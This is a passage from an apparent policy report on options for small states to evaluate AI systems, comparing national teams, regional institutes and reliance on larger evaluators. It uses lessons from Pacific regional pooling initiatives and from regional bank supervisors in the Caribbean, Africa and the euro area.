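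They asked companies to adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also asked members of the United Nations to build on existing arrangements and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities crossed an agreed threshold.

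The call fits the reliance view best, but imperfectly, because a state could get "trusted evaluation" from Britain's institute, a regional one or its own staff. The signatories also did not specify whether the new institution would test models itself or check that others had done so. Komaitis calls the demand for independent testing "essential" but has doubts about the institution, and would rather connect many centres of expertise than create one authority above them.

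The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, had not signed the demand for mandatory testing by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories could still require tests before a model goes on sale in their own markets, and a large bloc can do this more credibly than a small state.

In November, six governments, including Finland and Norway, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a more practical document, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also recognised that the Network can help make results more accessible to countries in different regions.

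If the signatories keep this promise, any state could look up a model before deciding whether to buy it. But the word "non-sensitive" may exclude a lot. Adan, Guest and Araujo had warned that companies might be less willing to accept testing if evaluators shared the results widely, and that governments might withhold findings about national security. A small state might learn that a model was good at cyberattacks without learning which systems it could break into.

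A state can try to get more through a bilateral agreement. Three days after the Paris declaration, Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two governments plan for AI Norway and Britain's institute to share testing practices and knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway could also offer cooperation on defence, computing and clean energy in the same deal, which a poorer state might find hard to match.

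Even a strong evaluator can lose access to new models. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that Britain's institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October newspaper report that the Trump administration had stopped asking American developers not to share models with the institute before release. The institute has no legal power to compel access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. A state that relied on British tests that autumn therefore also depended on a decision made in Washington.

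### What the large evaluators do not test

The large evaluators mostly do not test the systems that smaller states deploy, which is a deeper problem with relying on them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard see the national institutes as built to watch frontier models, and argue that none has a mandate to measure how a welfare or hospital AI system affects the people it scores. Rich countries have other forms of scrutiny that may catch some of these systems' failures. In much of the Global South, they say, the only scrutiny is the kind aimed at frontier models.

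An audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate, shows what reliance on larger evaluators can miss. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The auditors compared its predictions with what happened to patients in 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 68 per cent of the men it flagged but only 39 per cent of the women. It also missed a disproportionate share of the young women who did deteriorate. A London institute's test of whether a chatbot can help build a weapon would not detect these errors, even if the test were run well.

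The child-welfare system in their earlier audit had a related fault. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, where 1 is perfect. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. An official who read only the score would have trusted the system too much, and an evaluator who did not know how caseworkers used the alerts might not have thought to check the miss rate at that threshold.

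Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that evaluators should study impacts rather than models, and mostly need data on outcomes, not access to a model's weights. This seems right for harms that leave records, such as deaths in hospital or refused benefits. It cannot work for dangers that a government wants to discover before anyone is harmed, such as help with a biological weapon. Evidence of recorded harms and evidence of possible dangers serve different needs, and a state that relies on foreign evaluators gets mainly evidence of possible dangers.

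The division is not absolute. Singapore's institute has written guidance for the Network on testing a whole system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone. A large institute could also agree to audit another country's hospital software, but it would need patient records, native speakers and a host government willing to hear the results. Moving the work to a regional body would not close the gap by itself, because a regional institute that copied Britain's mandate would leave local systems just as untested.

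### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three arrangements want independent testing and common methods. They disagree partly about whether pooled services work. The case for a shared institute depends on governments continuing to use and fund it. People who prefer national teams or foreign assessments can point to the slow start of the ASEAN network as a reason to expect similar delays. The history of pooling in other public services can help settle this disagreement.

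The options also differ in how much power members must hand over. A network needs only agreement on methods, while a regional institute could give advice, run tests or, in principle, make binding decisions. Relying on a larger evaluator leaves every decision with the state, at least formally. A global body that verified compliance would need powers that many states have so far been reluctant to give anyone.

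The three options also differ in funding and in control over computing. Each country must fund its own national team, while a regional institute needs members or donors who pay every year. Relying on a larger evaluator costs a state very little because another country's taxpayers fund the tests, but the state has no say if that country cuts the budget or changes its priorities. National teams can rent their own machines, whereas members of a regional pool may have to queue for one computer in a host state. States that rely on a foreign evaluator have no control over its computers.

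The hardest disagreement is over who gets access to the models. Because developers are reluctant to give access, supporters of reliance would limit it to a few trusted institutes. Komaitis would use accreditation to extend it to more institutes, and advocates of pooling hope that a bloc can negotiate access that a small state could not get alone. All three approaches still depend largely on the developer's consent, except in the European Union, which can fine a developer that refuses access.

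## How often pooling has worked: twenty Pacific initiatives

Since at least the 1960s, Pacific island governments have shared services, including a university, an airline, a shipping line and a fisheries agency. Many of these countries are too small to provide every service alone. Nauru has about 10,000 people and could hardly employ its own brain surgeon. In *Regional Service Delivery among Pacific Island Countries*, Dornan and Newton Cain (2014) examined 20 pooling initiatives in the region. They rated 11 as at least partly successful and seven as failures, and could not judge the other two.

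### What the count measures

Dornan and Newton Cain reviewed the literature on the 20 initiatives and interviewed people involved in many of them. They included only schemes meant to deliver a service regionally instead of nationally, and separately listed 11 programmes that mainly trained national staff. Their criteria for judging the schemes included whether governments put them into practice, whether they lasted, whether they filled a gap in national services, and whether they delivered anything besides training.

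Dornan and Newton Cain warn that such ratings involve "a high degree of subjectivity", because the schemes had different aims and left little comparable data. Their own ratings changed between versions. *Regional Service Delivery among Small Island Developing States of the Pacific* (Dornan and Newton Cain, 2013), a working paper from a year earlier, counted eight failures and only one scheme that they could not judge. It also rated a commission that regulates shipping in Micronesia as a success, but by 2014 they called the commission's record debated, since nobody could tell how shipping would have fared without it. The seven failures in the final version seem to include a vaccine-buying scheme that they describe as a mixed success.

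Two of the seven failures, schemes to buy fuel and medicines, never began. *Pooling in the Pacific* (Dornan, Newton Cain and Howes, 2013) argues that dropping a scheme after studying it can be a sign of good policymaking. Excluding these two leaves 11 successes and five failures. But the list of successes is also generous, since it includes an Australian-led military and police mission to Solomon Islands that cost A$2.6 billion over ten years and has little in common with a shared technical institute.

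The count therefore shows that pooling among small states often works and often fails, but it does not mean that a new AI institute would have an 11 in 20 chance of success. The individual cases are more useful because they show what divided members.

### Tuna, aircraft and ships

Fisheries management is probably the clearest success. Tuna migrate through the waters of many states, so no state can protect the stock alone. The Forum Fisheries Agency, which has 17 members including Australia and New Zealand, registers and monitors fishing vessels, analyses data and advises its members in negotiations. A smaller group of eight, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, limits how many days fleets may fish in its members' waters. Dornan and Newton Cain judge that the two bodies provide these services more cheaply and efficiently than the states could separately.

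The smaller group has often acted first, agreeing on restrictions for foreign fleets that the wider membership later adopted. The larger agency supplied technical knowledge and, until 2010, served as the group's secretariat. Members still went against the group when their interests differed. Tuvalu helped defeat a conservation measure that would have hurt fishing in its own waters most, and Kiribati, unhappy with its share, issued more fishing days than the group had allotted it. Neither left, presumably because membership was still worth more to them than acting alone.

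The regional airline, Air Pacific, had no such hold on its members. Seven island governments owned shares in it in the 1970s, and several suspected that it mainly benefited Fiji, where it was based. In 1974 it cut flights to Honiara, the capital of Solomon Islands, to restore its profits. The government there complained that it had had no say and that the cut left the country isolated. Nauru and Western Samoa kept their own airlines, Tonga announced plans for one, and there were soon too many airlines for the market. The other governments were reluctant to put in more money, and by the 1980s Air Pacific was in effect a joint venture between Fiji and the Australian airline Qantas. It still flies as Fiji Airways, but no longer as a pooled regional airline.

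The Pacific Forum Line had a similar history. Governments set up the shipping company in the late 1970s because they feared that the move to container ships would leave small islands without a service. The government representatives on its board demanded unprofitable routes but were reluctant to pay for them, and the company made heavy losses. It survived by taking money from New Zealand and dropping the unprofitable routes, but it lost the support of the states that had depended on them. Samoa bought the company in 2012.

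Two plans for joint purchasing failed, although this kind of pooling looks easier because a large order should get a lower price. Regional leaders made joint fuel buying a priority in 2005, but larger countries had little to gain and only five small states signed up. Several of these then competed to host the storage depot, which would have brought donor money. The project never got past feasibility studies and ended when its own donor funding ran out. In 2009 health ministers rejected a World Health Organization plan for buying medicines jointly, because they had too little information and the planners had not consulted governments enough.

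Tuvalu and Kiribati buy medicines through the Fiji government's purchasing service. Dornan and Newton Cain count this as a success, although it is closer to relying on a larger neighbour than to running a shared body. The advantage is that the service was already experienced and had the staff and the warehouse.

According to the paper, pooling works best when it fills a clear gap. The regional tourism body, for instance, promotes the islands in Europe and Canada but leaves Australia and New Zealand to the national tourism agencies already active there. Conflicts of interest also need to be few or manageable. The regional trade offices reduce them by housing staff from each member government, who promote their own country. Good consultation and stable management maintain members' support, and a large parent organisation can supply expertise that a small new body lacks. The Pacific Aviation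 Safety Office, one of the failures, lacked both secure support from its members and this technical backing.

The evidence for conflicts of interest as an explanation is stronger than the evidence for good management or stable leadership. In the airline, shipping and fuel cases, governments withheld money or pursued rival plans after a visible dispute over who would benefit. It is easy to call management good after a scheme has succeeded, and stable leadership may be a result of success as well as a cause.

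### Pooling the auditors

The Pacific Regional Audit Initiative is the closest of the 20 cases to AI evaluation, because it pooled independent checking. A public audit office examines whether a government's accounts are accurate and whether its programmes work. Many Pacific audit offices had few qualified staff, and governments often produced their accounts years late. In 2008 the region's audit offices, which belong to the Pacific Association of Supreme Audit Institutions (PASAI), began this joint programme to raise all public audits to the same high standard.

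The Pacific Regional Audit Initiative's greatest success was a series of joint audits. The participating audit offices chose a topic that mattered across the region, and each used a shared method to examine its own government. They produced a report for each country and one for the region. According to the Asian Development Bank's *Independent Review of the Pacific Regional Audit Initiative 2008–2012* (2013), 15 offices took part in at least one of the first three audits, which covered solid waste, drinking water and fisheries. Some offices said that their governments had acted on the recommendations.

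Dornan and Newton Cain also rate the joint audits highly. They argue that governments received better information than their own audit offices could have produced, and that regional work avoids the conflicts of interest that affect auditing in very small states, where an auditor may know the officials being audited. PASAI still uses the method and is now running a joint audit of government payrolls, with a regional report due in 2027.

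The smallest states needed more direct help. Under a separate sub-regional programme, outside staff worked with the audit offices of Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu. *Regional Collaboration to Close the Accountability Gap* (2017) describes how the programme helped Kiribati and Tuvalu complete financial audits and train staff between 2009 and 2016. Dornan and Newton Cain considered this work less successful than the joint audits. Donors had driven it, and the two found that members clearly lacked commitment in some of its projects.

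The development bank's evaluators called the initiative "generally successful", but the audit offices were still well short of its main goal, which was for 80 per cent of them to reach level 3, "functional", on a 0-to-5 scale by the end of 2012. Ten of 15 offices rated themselves at that level or higher in 2007–08, and nine of 15 did in 2011. The earlier ratings used an unfinished version of the scale, so this may not have been a real decline. Delays in preparing government accounts held the auditors back, and the initiative could do little about that.

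The evaluators recommended that outsiders do some of the work in countries that were unlikely ever to keep enough qualified staff. This is an important admission because the programme was built largely around training. The evaluation was also fairly sympathetic, since the bank had helped to fund the initiative and its evaluators relied heavily on the views of the audit heads who received the support.

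Ten years later, Tetra Tech's *Pacific Association of Supreme Audit Institutions (PASAI) delivery against its 2014-2024 Strategy* (2023) similarly concluded that a coordinated regional approach was still the most effective and efficient way to support the audit offices. One reason was that it put auditors-general, who can be professionally isolated in a small country, in touch with their peers. But PASAI's staff were spread too thinly, and some audit offices were too busy with routine work to absorb all the training it offered. Offices in the northern Pacific, most of which must follow American standards, sometimes found the help less suited to them.

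Differences between countries remained large. On an international scale from 0 to 4, Fiji's audit office scored 2.32 and Nauru's 0.53, although Nauru was one of the three states chosen for special support. PASAI had no baseline data for its goals, so Tetra Tech could not properly measure progress since 2014. PASAI commissioned the evaluation, and its Australian and New Zealand funders helped oversee it, according to *Evaluation Report*, a note from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT).

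There is good evidence that small audit offices can do useful joint work, but much weaker evidence that 15 years of regional support enabled the weakest offices to work on their own.

### Donor money and accountability

Members of the audit initiative paid NZ$2,600 in fees towards a budget of NZ$3.2 million, less than a tenth of one per cent. This is an extreme case, but Dornan and Newton Cain found that donors supplied, on average, over 80 per cent of the funding for the 20 initiatives. They also collected figures for the larger regional organisations. In the table, the donor share includes the membership fees that Australia and New Zealand pay.

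| Organisation and year | Income (A$ million) | Share from Pacific island members | Share from donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islands Forum Secretariat, 2012 | 15.8 | 3% | 90% |
| Forum Fisheries Agency, 2009 | 13.4 | 4% | 59% |
| Secretariat of the Pacific Community, 2011 | 89.0 | 2% | 90% |
| University of the South Pacific, 2011 | 82.4 | 34% | 21% |

Dornan and Newton Cain argue that donor funding weakens accountability. A regional body that does not need its members' money is under less pressure to do what they want, and members have little reason to monitor a service that seems free. Donors may also keep funding schemes that members do not value, and the members then lose interest. They note that some governments even resisted paying $1,000 towards a regional centre that gave advice on telecommunications and information technology.

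The cause can also run the other way, since governments may refuse to pay for a body because they already consider it someone else's project. Donor money has also kept some useful services running, including the shipping line for a time. In the paper's table, nine of the 11 successes had significant donor funding, compared with five of the seven apparent failures. These numbers are far too small to prove much, but there is no sign in them that donor money by itself makes pooling fail. There is better evidence for the complaint about whom the shared body ends up serving.

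The problem is worse when a donor has a stake in the work. One of the 11 successes was an office that advised 13 island governments in trade negotiations with Australia and New Zealand, both major donors in the region. Dornan and Newton Cain report that dependence on outside funding hampered the office's work.

### The University of the South Pacific and its host

The University of the South Pacific had much stronger support from its members. Twelve governments own it, and in 2011 they supplied about a third of its income. Dornan and Newton Cain rated it a success in 2014 and credited its leadership with stabilising it after a difficult period. But staff outside Fiji were already complaining of a "Suva bias" towards the main campus in Fiji's capital.

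Fiji hosts the university and contributes more than any other member, which gave its government great power over the institution. In 2019 a new vice-chancellor, Pal Ahluwalia, alleged mismanagement under his predecessor. Fiji's government later stopped paying its grants and called for an independent investigation. In February 2021 it deported Ahluwalia, saying he had broken immigration law. The university's council, which includes representatives of the member states, kept him in the job, and he ran the university from its campuses in other countries.

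The dispute eased only after an election brought a new government to power in Fiji in December 2022. By February 2023 the university's director in Cook Islands was welcoming Fiji's renewed funding and Ahluwalia's return, according to PINA's *USP Cook Islands director welcomes Fiji funding and Vice Chancellor’s return* (2023). The other members had protected the vice-chancellor's job but could not make Fiji admit him or pay its share.

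The university has kept operating since then. Matairakula (2026) reports in *Tuvalu Governor-General installed as USP Chancellor* that it had 1,341 graduates at its September 2026 ceremonies and installed Tuvalu's governor-general as chancellor. In November its council met in Samoa and endorsed Transform Aqorau, head of Solomon Islands National University, as the next vice-chancellor. Rabonu (2026) reports in *Professor Aqorau endorsed as next USP Vice-Chancellor* that his contract was still to be settled.

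Its success rating has held up in that it still teaches and its members still choose its leaders together. But a study in 2014 could not have measured how it would cope with a hostile host government. Its campuses and centres in every member country probably helped it survive, because its leader could work from another country. An AI institute with all its staff and computers in one capital would be easier for a host government to shut down.

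### From audits and tuna to AI systems

The joint audits are most directly relevant to AI systems that governments use. Suppose five countries use software to decide who gets welfare payments. A shared institute could write one test method and train the testers, and each country could apply the method to its own system and records. The results would be comparable, and no country would have to send confidential data abroad. Members would also learn whether an error came from one badly run office or from a product that several countries had bought.

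The auditors' experience also suggests two problems this approach would face. An evaluator cannot check whether a hospital's AI system misses sick patients if the hospital does not record what happened to them, just as an audit office cannot check accounts that a ministry has not prepared. Some member states would also be unable to keep the testers the institute trained. The institute would have to run the tests for those states itself, as the bank's evaluators recommended for audits.

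The auditors and the fisheries bodies offer little guidance on getting access to the most advanced AI models, because they have advantages that a regional institute of small states would usually lack with a foreign AI developer. A public auditor usually has a legal right to see the government's books, and foreign fleets need permission to fish in the islands' waters, so the islands can charge them and set conditions.

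AI evaluation meets the condition of filling a clear gap, since most small states have nobody doing it. That gap may close if donors pay for national AI offices, and a regional institute could then compete with its own members, much as Air Pacific did with the national airlines. The institute would reduce this risk by starting with work that no member was doing, such as tests in a shared language, and leaving existing national teams to continue their own work.

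Distance should matter less for AI than it did for ships and aircraft, because testers can share software and results online and adding a country does not require a new route. But the audit offices of Palau and the Marshall Islands missed their interviews for the Tetra Tech evaluation because of poor internet connections, so remote testing would not reach every member equally well.

An AI institute would face a dispute much like the airline's over flights to Honiara. With a limited budget, its managers would have to choose between testing a system that a large member uses and one that matters only to a small island. If they always chose the test that benefited the most people, the smallest members would get little for their fees. Guaranteeing each member a set number of tests would be less efficient, but it would give every government a reason to stay.

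Dornan and Newton Cain argue that shared bodies earn trust by solving problems for their members over many years. The audit initiative took two years to design and finished its first three joint audits over the next four years. AI models change much faster than that, so a new institute would probably have to publish useful tests before its members had agreed on how to run it.

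## Regional bank supervision: what happens when members hand over binding powers

The Pacific bodies mostly gave advice or provided services, and governments could often ignore decisions they disliked. A bank supervisor can fine a bank, remove its managers or close it. Four groups of states have given such powers to a regional body, so their record shows what happens at Level 3 of delegation, where the shared body acts as the authority.

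The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB) supervises banks in six independent island states and two British territories, Anguilla and Montserrat. The Banking Commission of the West African Monetary Union covers eight countries, and the Central African Banking Commission (COBAC, from its French initials) covers six. In both African unions, the governor of the regional central bank chairs the commission. The largest of the four supervisors is the euro area's Single Supervisory Mechanism, through which the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities have supervised banks together since November 2014.

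The members of each group share a currency, so a banking crisis in one country can hurt all of them. That risk gave governments a strong reason to accept a common supervisor. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and reviews their economies, holds yearly talks with the regional institutions of all four groups. Much of the evidence on the three smaller groups comes from its reports.

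### Who licenses, punishes and votes

| | Eastern Caribbean | West Africa | Central Africa | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences a bank | Central bank | National finance minister, bound by the commission's opinion | National finance minister, with the commission's consent | ECB, on a national authority's proposal |
| Inspects it | Central bank | Commission | Commission | Joint teams for large banks, national authorities for small ones |
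| Punishes it | Central bank | Commission | Commission | ECB or national authority, depending on the bank and the law it broke |
| Closes it | Central bank revokes the licence | Commission withdraws the licence, minister appoints the liquidator | Commission withdraws the licence | ECB withdraws the licence, an EU board or national law governs the winding-up |
| Votes | One minister per member, on a council above the central bank | Central bank governor, eight national officials, eight appointed experts | Commission members, chaired by the central bank governor | National supervisors and ECB representatives, with a right of objection for the ECB's Governing Council |
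| Ministers keep | Seats on the council, some regulations, supervision of non-banks | Formal licensing, influence over the board, appeals | Formal licensing, rescue of weak banks | No vote on individual banks |

Eastern Caribbean finance ministers lost the most power in a single reform. According to the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB), the Banking Act 2015 made it the licensing authority and created a single licence that lets a bank open branches across the union if the ECCB approves the premises. When St Kitts and Nevis debated the Act, critics objected that ministers would lose control of their own banking sectors, Nodal reported in *Sancionan ley que busca reformar el sector bancario en el Caribe Oriental*. Parliament passed the Act unamended after two days. The ministers still sit on the Monetary Council, the highest authority over the ECCB.

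West African ministers still sign bank licences, but a regional commission largely decides what they sign. The IMF's *Detailed Assessment Report on the Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2022), which two consultants wrote for the IMF and the World Bank, describes the procedure. The commission sends the minister its opinion, and the minister has 30 days to issue a matching order. If the minister does nothing, the commission notifies the bank and the opinion takes effect. A government that disagrees can appeal to the union's Council of Ministers, which decides unanimously. No government had appealed by the time of the report, perhaps because it would have had to persuade all the others.

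The unanimity rule has the opposite effect when a bank appeals against a penalty. All eight ministers must agree to uphold the penalty, so one government can cancel it. Suppose, for illustration, that each minister independently had only a 5 per cent chance of siding with the bank. The chance that all eight would uphold the penalty would be 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, so the bank would win about one appeal in three. The ministers have upheld penalties against some individuals who appealed, but the commission may still hesitate to punish a bank if it knows that one friendly government can cancel the penalty.

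The ECB's procedure puts the burden on those who want to block a supervisory decision. Its Supervisory Board agrees on a draft, normally by simple majority, and the draft takes effect unless the Governing Council, which includes the national central bank governors, objects within ten working days.

A shared AI institute would face a similar choice about how to approve critical reports. If publication required consensus, a government could block findings about a system it had bought, but it would need other members' support to do so if the institute could publish unless a majority objected.

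### The two Anguilla banks

Anguilla has about 15,000 people. In 2013 its two locally owned banks, the National Bank of Anguilla and the Caribbean Commercial Bank, held 76.7 per cent of the territory's banking assets, according to Searchlight's *ECCB takes over two largest banks in Anguilla* (2013). Central Banking's *Eastern Caribbean Central Bank takes over Anguilla’s largest two banks* reported that both had too little capital and more bad loans than the central bank allowed.

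The regional agreement gave the central bank emergency powers to take over a failing bank, but ministers helped decide whether to use them. The ECCB (2013) said it presented its concerns to a sub-committee of ministers, which recommended the takeover. The central bank took control of both banks at 2 p.m. on 12 August 2013, with support from Anguilla's government and Britain. The Anguillian's *CM* (2013) reported that 19 central bank officials were involved and that the takeover would last six months "in the first instance".

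The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's conservatorship of two Anguillan banks lasted 32 months. A year after the takeover, international auditors were still completing the banks' accounts, according to Searchlight's *ECCB extends conservatorship of CCB (Anguilla) Ltd and NBA Ltd* (2014). Regional control did not protect one of them, the Caribbean Commercial Bank, from a local court order. In June 2015 bailiffs forced it to close on a Friday, when construction workers were there to collect their wages. A court had let the bailiffs seize assets to pay more than EC$1 million (about US$370,000) to a former managing director whom the bank had wrongfully dismissed, Caribbean News Service (2015) reported.

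The longest dispute was over national consent. The central bank could seize a bank under the existing agreement, but it needed new laws in Anguilla to carry out its bank restructuring plan. The Monetary Council agreed on reforms in February 2015, and Anguilla's chief minister signed the amended agreement, but Mitchell (2016) points out that his signature did not make it law on the island. In an earlier essay defending the reform, Mitchell (2015) noted that all six independent states had already passed the new Banking Act, while Anguilla and Montserrat had not. Opponents there thought the Act gave the central bank too much power, and in Mitchell's view they had delayed it by about six months.

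Anguilla's House of Assembly eventually passed the laws. On 18 April 2016 the island's Governor assented to them on the instructions of a British minister, according to The Anguillian (2016). Four days later the central bank closed the two old banks, and on 25 April the new National Commercial Bank of Anguilla opened in their buildings. The Anguillian (2016) reported that the old banks' employees had received termination letters and now worked month to month. The central bank acknowledged in its *Update on Resolution of Intervened Banks in Anguilla* that the process had "taken longer than expected".

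Most ordinary depositors kept their money. Deposits of up to EC$2.8 million moved to the new bank, and a trust was to repay anything above that over ten years. Customers of the old banks' offshore subsidiaries did worse, because the subsidiaries had placed money with their parent banks and the new bank did not take over those debts. The customers' representatives went to court. Anguilla's government had to borrow to help pay for the rescue, so local taxpayers bore much of the cost of a plan that a regional body had designed.

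The central bank's emergency powers prevented a sudden collapse but were not enough to resolve the crisis. It is hard to know how much of the delay came from the missing laws, since the audits were also slow and the banks were in very poor condition. Britain's role also makes Anguilla unusual, because in an independent state no outside minister could have instructed the Governor to sign. Members of a shared AI institute with binding powers would therefore need to pass matching laws before the first dispute, including rules on who pays when the institute orders a ministry to switch off a system.

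### Insurers and credit unions

The ECCB supervises banks, but national regulators kept responsibility for insurers and for credit unions, which take deposits and make loans much as banks do. This arrangement's weakness became clear in 2009, when the Trinidadian group CL Financial collapsed. Its insurance companies, supervised by small national regulators, had sold high-interest savings products throughout the Eastern Caribbean. Many policyholders lost savings or waited years for partial repayment, and governments across the region had to work out a joint response.

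The gap remained seventeen years later. The IMF's *2026 Discussion on Common Policies of Member Countries* (2026) found that supervision of non-banks in the union "remains fragmented". It called for the prompt creation of an Eastern Caribbean Financial Standards Board and for minimum standards for credit unions. Without them, lending can move from banks to firms under looser rules, which is known as regulatory arbitrage.

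Regional supervision of the banks has faults too. The IMF wanted the central bank to make banks set aside enough money for old bad loans, and found that a third of the banks met the requirement partly by counting reserves that were also part of their capital. It also repeated an earlier recommendation, still outstanding, to strengthen the central bank's autonomy. Banks in the Eastern Caribbean are probably better supervised than credit unions, but regional control has not made their supervisor strict.

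Arbitrage would be a danger for AI too. If a shared institute could bar commercial products but had no power over software that ministries built themselves, a welfare ministry could avoid a difficult test by building its own system. The institute's mandate should therefore be defined by what a system does to people, regardless of who built it.

### Governments on the board in West Africa

The West African commission supervised 384 institutions in 2020, including 152 banks and similar lenders. Its Supervision Board has 17 voting members. Eight are senior finance ministry officials, one from each member state. The central bank governor chairs the board and proposes another eight members, whom the Council of Ministers appoints for their expertise.

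The IMF assessors saw "a substantial risk of political interference" in this arrangement. The treaty forbids the central bank to take instructions from governments but does not forbid the commission to do so, and the commission's members have only a code of ethics. There was no open competition for the expert seats, and the commission could not provide the experts' CVs when the assessors asked. The assessors recommended that the national officials stay on the board but lose their votes.

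The enforcement record gives some reason to take the risk seriously. About 20 institutions, largely state-owned banks, failed to meet the minimum capital ratio, and some had negative equity, meaning their debts were greater than their assets. The commission could suspend their operations, dismiss their managers or close them. But in serious cases it almost always issued a reprimand, and sometimes put off a decision from one meeting to the next. The assessors thought that banks with negative equity should close.

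Political pressure is a plausible explanation for this leniency, but the assessors did not show that any minister had intervened. Closing a state-owned bank is difficult even for an independent supervisor, because depositors may panic and the government must find money to repay them. The law also made fines weak by capping them at 300 million CFA francs per bank, or about €457,000. That was less than 0.1 per cent of the average bank's assets, which were about 364 billion francs.

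Staffing was a separate problem, because the commission's secretariat grew from 120 people in 2015 to 131 in 2020 while the number of institutions it supervised rose by more than a third. Much of the increase in institutions came from microfinance lenders, which are usually simpler than banks.

| | 2007 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions supervised | 112 | 384 |
| Staff in the supervision departments | 39 | 74 |
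| Institutions per member of those departments | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Staff who monitor institutions from the office | 17 | 17 |

The 17 office-based supervisors were responsible for an average of about 22 institutions each, and they collected much of the data by hand because their software was not ready. Support work occupied 43 per cent of the secretariat's staff. The assessors attributed this partly to the distance between the commission in Abidjan and its parent central bank in Dakar, which leads the two to duplicate some administration.

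But only eight of the commission's staff resigned in five years, and only one of those left for a bank. The commission offered a career at a large central bank with its own training programme, and staff had to wait two years before joining a firm they had supervised. This supports the argument that a shared body can keep specialists better than a tiny national office can, although AI companies can outbid a public employer by much more than West African banks can.

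Shared law was also slow to change. The central bank and the Council of Ministers can adopt many rules for the whole union, but eight national parliaments must each pass a new banking law. A delay of a year or two may be tolerable for bank capital rules, but a list of dangerous AI capabilities could be out of date by the time the last parliament voted.

The IMF credited the WAMU Banking Commission with stronger licensing powers and much better rules than in 2008, and the commission's *2022 Annual Report* (2024) describes its first plans for handling the failure of large banks. Changing its relationship with governments has been harder. The IMF's assessment (2022) called for new statutes to make the commission more independent and for more consistent sanctions. In May 2025 the IMF (2025) was still urging the union to carry out the assessment's remaining recommendations.

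### Capacity and political will in Central Africa

Between 2018 and 2025 the World Bank spent $30.9 million on a project to strengthen COBAC and two other regional financial institutions. In the World Bank's own evaluation, *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review*, Ntungwanayo found that COBAC had adopted new manuals for judging banks by their level of risk, acquired a computer system for supervision and trained 40 of its staff. The project closed two years late, partly because of the pandemic and equipment shortages.

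The evaluation rated the project's work on financial stability "high" and linked it to a fall in bad loans and in the number of banks breaking the rules. The evidence for that link is weak, because the project's completion report, on which the evaluation drew, did not examine how much of the improvement the project caused. The cost figures are more useful for the case for pooling. Reforming payment systems through one regional programme rather than separate national ones saved an estimated $30 million, although this too is the World Bank's estimate of its own project.

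In the month the project closed, the IMF's *Common Policies in Support of Member Countries Reform Programs* (2025) still listed strengthening COBAC's supervisory capacity among its priorities. It also called for strict enforcement against banks that broke the rules, no further delay in government-led recapitalisation, and action on banks that could not survive. The two assessments are compatible, because COBAC can have better software and still leave a failing bank open if the government that should rescue or close it does neither.

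COBAC does sometimes act firmly. It punished 12 banks for failings that included serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Central African Banking Commission (COBAC) has sanctioned 12 banks*. Its hardest cases are banks whose owner or largest borrower is a member government. The IMF's *Central African Economic and Monetary Community* (2025) recommended ending the rule that automatically treats banks' loans to governments as risk-free. Banks would then have to hold more capital against those loans, and governments that already struggled to borrow would probably have to pay more to do so.

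The heads of state promised in December 2024 to support COBAC's independence and capacity, and the regional central bank gave the IMF new commitments on its supervision. These steps may help, but the African record suggests that a shared body with binding powers is weakest when it has to use them against its own members. A regional AI institute would face this problem early, because governments run many of the AI systems that most need testing in smaller states, such as those that decide on welfare payments.

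### Joint teams in the euro area

The ECB directly supervises about 110 banks, which hold more than four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller ones. A bank normally counts as "significant", and so comes under direct ECB supervision, if its assets exceed €30 billion. It can also qualify because of its importance to a national economy, its cross-border business or its receipt of European rescue money. The three largest banks in each country normally qualify too, so even small states have banks that the ECB supervises directly.

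Each large bank has a joint supervisory team. The coordinator works for the ECB and normally comes from a different country than the bank. The other members come from the ECB and from the national authorities of the countries where the bank operates. The team reviews the bank's accounts and risk models, meets its managers, plans inspections and drafts decisions for the Supervisory Board. The national members know the language, the local law and often the bank's history, while the coordinator has less reason to protect a national champion. Coordinators change banks every few years so that they do not grow too close to the managers.

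A shared AI institute could copy this use of mixed teams without any binding powers. A team testing hospital software in Rwanda might have a leader from Kenya, two Rwandan clinicians and a statistician from the institute. The Rwandan members would understand the records, and the leader would not answer to the ministry that bought the system.

National supervisors oversee small banks, but the ECB has some powers over them too. It grants and withdraws the licences of all banks and can issue general instructions to national supervisors. It can also take over a small bank's supervision to ensure consistent standards.

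Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a public development bank that belongs to a German state, tried to stay under national supervision. Its assets exceeded the €30 billion threshold for direct ECB supervision, but the law allows exceptions in "particular circumstances", and the bank argued that its business was so safe that German supervision was sufficient. In May 2019 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the bank's appeal. The lower court had ruled that the bank would have to show that national supervision could achieve the law's aims better than the ECB could, and the bank had argued only that national supervision was good enough.

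The ruling confirmed that the ECB holds the authority over all euro area banks, and that national supervisors assist it by supervising the smaller ones. Seven weeks later, a change to EU law took effect that exempted the bank and several other German development banks from the ordinary banking rules, and therefore from ECB supervision. The Court had rejected the bank's claim to special treatment, but it could not stop governments and the European Parliament from changing the law.

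### ABLV and the limits of a central decision

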